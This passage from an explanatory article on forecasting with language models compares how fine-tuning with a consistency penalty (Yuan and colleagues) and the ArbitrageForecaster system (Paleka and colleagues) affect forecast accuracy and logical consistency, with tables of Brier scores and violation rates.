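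Ruling out such dips requires a separate proof. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* describes one for networks with ReLU activations, which are made up of many pieces, each with a constant slope. A solver searches for the piece with the lowest slope in the monotone input. If that slope isn't negative, the network is monotone everywhere. Each piece corresponds to a combination of neurons being on or off, and 50 neurons have about 10¹⁵ combinations. Solvers can exclude many of them at once, but Sartor and colleagues warn that the search can still take too much computation to be practical.

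Such a proof works only when the ordered quantity is a numerical input, so it doesn't apply to forecasting questions written in prose. Developers who train a language model with a penalty therefore have to measure the remaining violations on new questions.

### Revising forecasts with their reasoning

Yuan and colleagues trained a language model with such a penalty and gave it the evidence behind each forecast. Their method has three steps:

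1. For each question from ForecastBench, Claude Opus 4.7 writes a group of related questions. They include the question's opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must come true, and a ladder of nested events. A group contains about seven questions on average, including the original.
2. GPT-5.1 forecasts each question separately, after a web search restricted to sources published before the question's release. It also explains its reasoning and lists factors on both sides and the main uncertainties.
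3. A smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads all the questions, forecasts and explanations in the group and revises each forecast.

A language model checked the related questions and approved 1,562 of the 1,587 ladders in the test set. The researchers examined 50 of these by hand and found no mistakes, which suggests that fewer than about 6% of the approved ladders are faulty.

The researchers had Qwen answer each question with yes or no. The revised forecast was its probability for "yes" divided by its combined probability for "yes" and "no". They then *fine-tuned* the model (trained it further for this task) with a three-part loss.

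| Part of the loss | Weight | What it measures | Which questions it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.33 | Brier score | Original questions with known outcomes |
| Proximity | 0.34 | Squared distance from GPT-5.1's forecasts | All |
| Consistency | 0.33 | Squared errors on opposites and alternatives, plus five times the hinge violation on ladders | All |

The training questions came out between March 2025 and February 2026. The test used 243 questions from prediction markets and 1,344 based on datasets, all released after Qwen3.6. The two sets count equally in the results, so each market question has about 5.5 times the weight of a dataset question.

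Fine-tuning reduced the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138 (9.3%) and the mean hinge violation from 0.0186 to 0.0032 (82.5%). Both reductions were statistically significant. The Brier score improved by 11.1% on market questions and 7.7% on dataset questions. The researchers compared these results with simpler corrections and with versions of their method that lacked one component.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in monotonicity violations |
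|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.6 | −9.3% | −82.5% |
| The same without the consistency penalty | −9.7% | −37.4% |
| The same with ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −49.8% |
| The same without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −79.4% |
| GPT-5.1 in place of the fine-tuned model | −5.8% | −2.2% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 runs | −6.6% | −53.5% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% |
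| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent, without the reasoning | +4.0% | −100% |

Projection improved the Brier score by 2.8% in the paper's experiment. The paper warns that projection can reduce accuracy, and this can still be correct for individual questions. Projection is guaranteed to reduce the total error over the whole group of questions, but the researchers calculated the Brier score only on the original ones. The error on those could have risen, as it did for the 1% margin in the election example, but on average it fell. The significance tests compare projection with the fine-tuned model, not with GPT-5.1's raw forecasts, so the 2.8% improvement may be partly luck. This projection also enforced the rules for opposites and alternatives, so the improvement doesn't come from ordering the ladders alone.

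A different correction did reduce accuracy. When the researchers gave GPT-5.1 the forecasts and the rules and told it to revise the forecasts as a group, it removed every violation but worsened the Brier score by 4%. The mathematical guarantee covers only the closest consistent set of forecasts, and GPT-5.1 could have chosen a different one.

### Where the accuracy came from

The reasoning mattered most for accuracy. Without it, Qwen could identify which forecasts conflicted but had no evidence about which was more reliable. It improved by 2.7%, about the same as the projection.

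The consistency penalty, by contrast, did not measurably affect accuracy. The version without it had a slightly better Brier score, but the difference was well within chance (*p* = 0.70). The related questions weren't necessary for accuracy either, since ten runs of the same question worked about as well (*p* = 0.78). Yuan and colleagues say that all three components are needed to improve accuracy and consistency together. These results fit that claim, but the penalty and the related questions mainly improved consistency.

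Even the 9.3% is not clearly better than the results of simpler methods. Its differences from the average of ten runs (*p* = 0.21) and from an untrained GPT-5.1 that read the same material (*p* = 0.17) could both be chance. The fine-tuned model was far more consistent than either.

That consistency made the revised forecasts almost as accurate on the opposite questions as on the originals. Before the revision, GPT-5.1's Brier score was 0.176 on the opposite questions and 0.152 on the originals, although a forecast for one should determine the forecast for the other. After the revision, the scores were 0.141 and 0.138. The training never used the outcomes of the opposite questions directly, so the model's accuracy on them had to come from the originals and the rules that connect the two.

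### ArbitrageForecaster

In 2024, Paleka and colleagues tried to make forecasts more accurate just by making them consistent, without training or outcomes. Their system, ArbitrageForecaster, writes a question related to the user's, gets forecasts for both from GPT-4o mini, and returns a corrected answer to the user's question. The corrected forecasts are the prices that give a bettor the largest guaranteed profit under the arbitrage metric. For two wordings of the same question, this means averaging the log-odds of the two forecasts.

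The corrected answers can still contradict each other. Suppose GPT-4o mini gives 50% for a question, 60% for a rewording, and 70% for a rewording of the rewording. The system averages the 50% and the 60% to correct its answer to the original question to about 55%. But it averages the 60% and the 70% to answer the first rewording, which gives about 65%. Repeating the correction on the corrected answers brings the two closer together.

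With all ten of Paleka and colleagues' rules, one round would take 49 model calls per question, while four rounds would take nearly six million and cost about $2,500. They therefore used only three rules. Two concern negations and rewordings. The third, *expected evidence*, says that the probability of *A* must equal the average of its probabilities if *B* happens and if *B* does not, weighted by how likely each case is.

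The table shows average violations under the arbitrage metric after four rounds, on questions from news articles.

| Rules used in the correction | Violations of those rules | Violations on nested events | Violations of all ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 to 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Rewording | 0.013 to 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
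| Negation and rewording | 0.036 to 0.003 and 0.013 to 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 to 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

All four versions of the system made forecasts more consistent with the rules they used. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the system didn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency with other rules. The Brier score improved in two versions and worsened in two. Correcting for negation increased violations of the rule for conditional probabilities from 0.062 to 0.131. But violations of the rule for nested events fell in all four versions, although none of them used it.

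Averaging probably explains some of this improvement. After four rounds of rewording, each answer combines the forecasts for five wordings, with weights of 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. If the errors in the log-odds are independent and equally large, averaging roughly halves their typical size, so noise puts fewer pairs in the wrong order. The improvement on nested events therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o mini's underlying forecasts became more coherent.

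The worse Brier scores may have a similar explanation. If GPT-4o mini, like GPT-5.1, forecasts negated questions less accurately than the originals, the correction for negation mixes poorer forecasts into better ones. The total error over a question and its negation may still fall, but the Brier scores in the table cover only the original questions.

### Consistency as a training signal

Training on consistency alone would be most useful for questions about 2035 or later, which will have no outcomes for years. Yuan and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether this would work, because their loss included outcomes in every version they report. The version trained without the consistency penalty was just as accurate, so the outcomes and the reasoning more likely explain the improvement. ArbitrageForecaster used no outcomes, and its accuracy didn't improve reliably. But it also had an older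 base model and no training, so the missing outcomes may not be the only reason.

Without outcomes, Yuan and colleagues' loss would contain only the distance from the original forecasts and the penalty for violations, as in the calculation with 0.40 and 0.50. If the penalty on the ladders were strong enough, the model could do no better on that loss than reproduce the isotonic projection, which can be computed without training a model.

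A trained model could still improve on the projection if the corrections followed a pattern. For example, forecasts that rely on a single opinion poll might usually be too high compared with the forecasts for related questions. The model could then learn from the explanations to lower such forecasts, even for a new question with no related ones. But if the original forecaster made the same mistake on every related question, the forecasts would be consistent with each other and the penalty would not correct the mistake.

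Consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate, but that correlation comes from models that were not trained on the consistency tests. Paleka and colleagues warn that it may weaken once training rewards consistency directly, because a measure becomes less informative when people optimise for it (*Goodhart's law*). In one small example, the version of ArbitrageForecaster that corrected for negation reduced violations of the negation rule by almost 90%, but its Brier score got worse.

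They suggest having a second model write tests that it expects the forecaster to fail, so that the forecaster can't succeed by learning a fixed set of tests. To limit computation, developers could pick a few rules at random for each question. They also suggest training a model repeatedly on its own corrected forecasts, much as the game-playing program AlphaZero improved by learning from its own games.

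Any such training needs tests on rules it didn't reward, because consistency can improve unevenly. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) compares the language model Qwen3-8B before and after *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding some of its answers. On Paleka and colleagues' published questions about events up to 2028, arbitrage violations fell by 67% on nested events, such as the same event happening by successive deadlines. Over all ten rules they fell by only 15%, and consistency on negations got worse.

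To test training without labels directly, researchers could fine-tune two copies of the same model on the same questions, one with outcomes and one without, and compare both with the projection. Developers might also combine the two signals, using outcomes for questions that resolve within months and the consistency penalty for ladders that extend to 2035. The outcomes would teach the model how to weigh evidence, and the penalty would link its long-range forecasts to its short-range ones. Yuan and colleagues tested their model only on questions that resolved within a few months, so it is unknown whether the gain in accuracy would carry over to distant dates.
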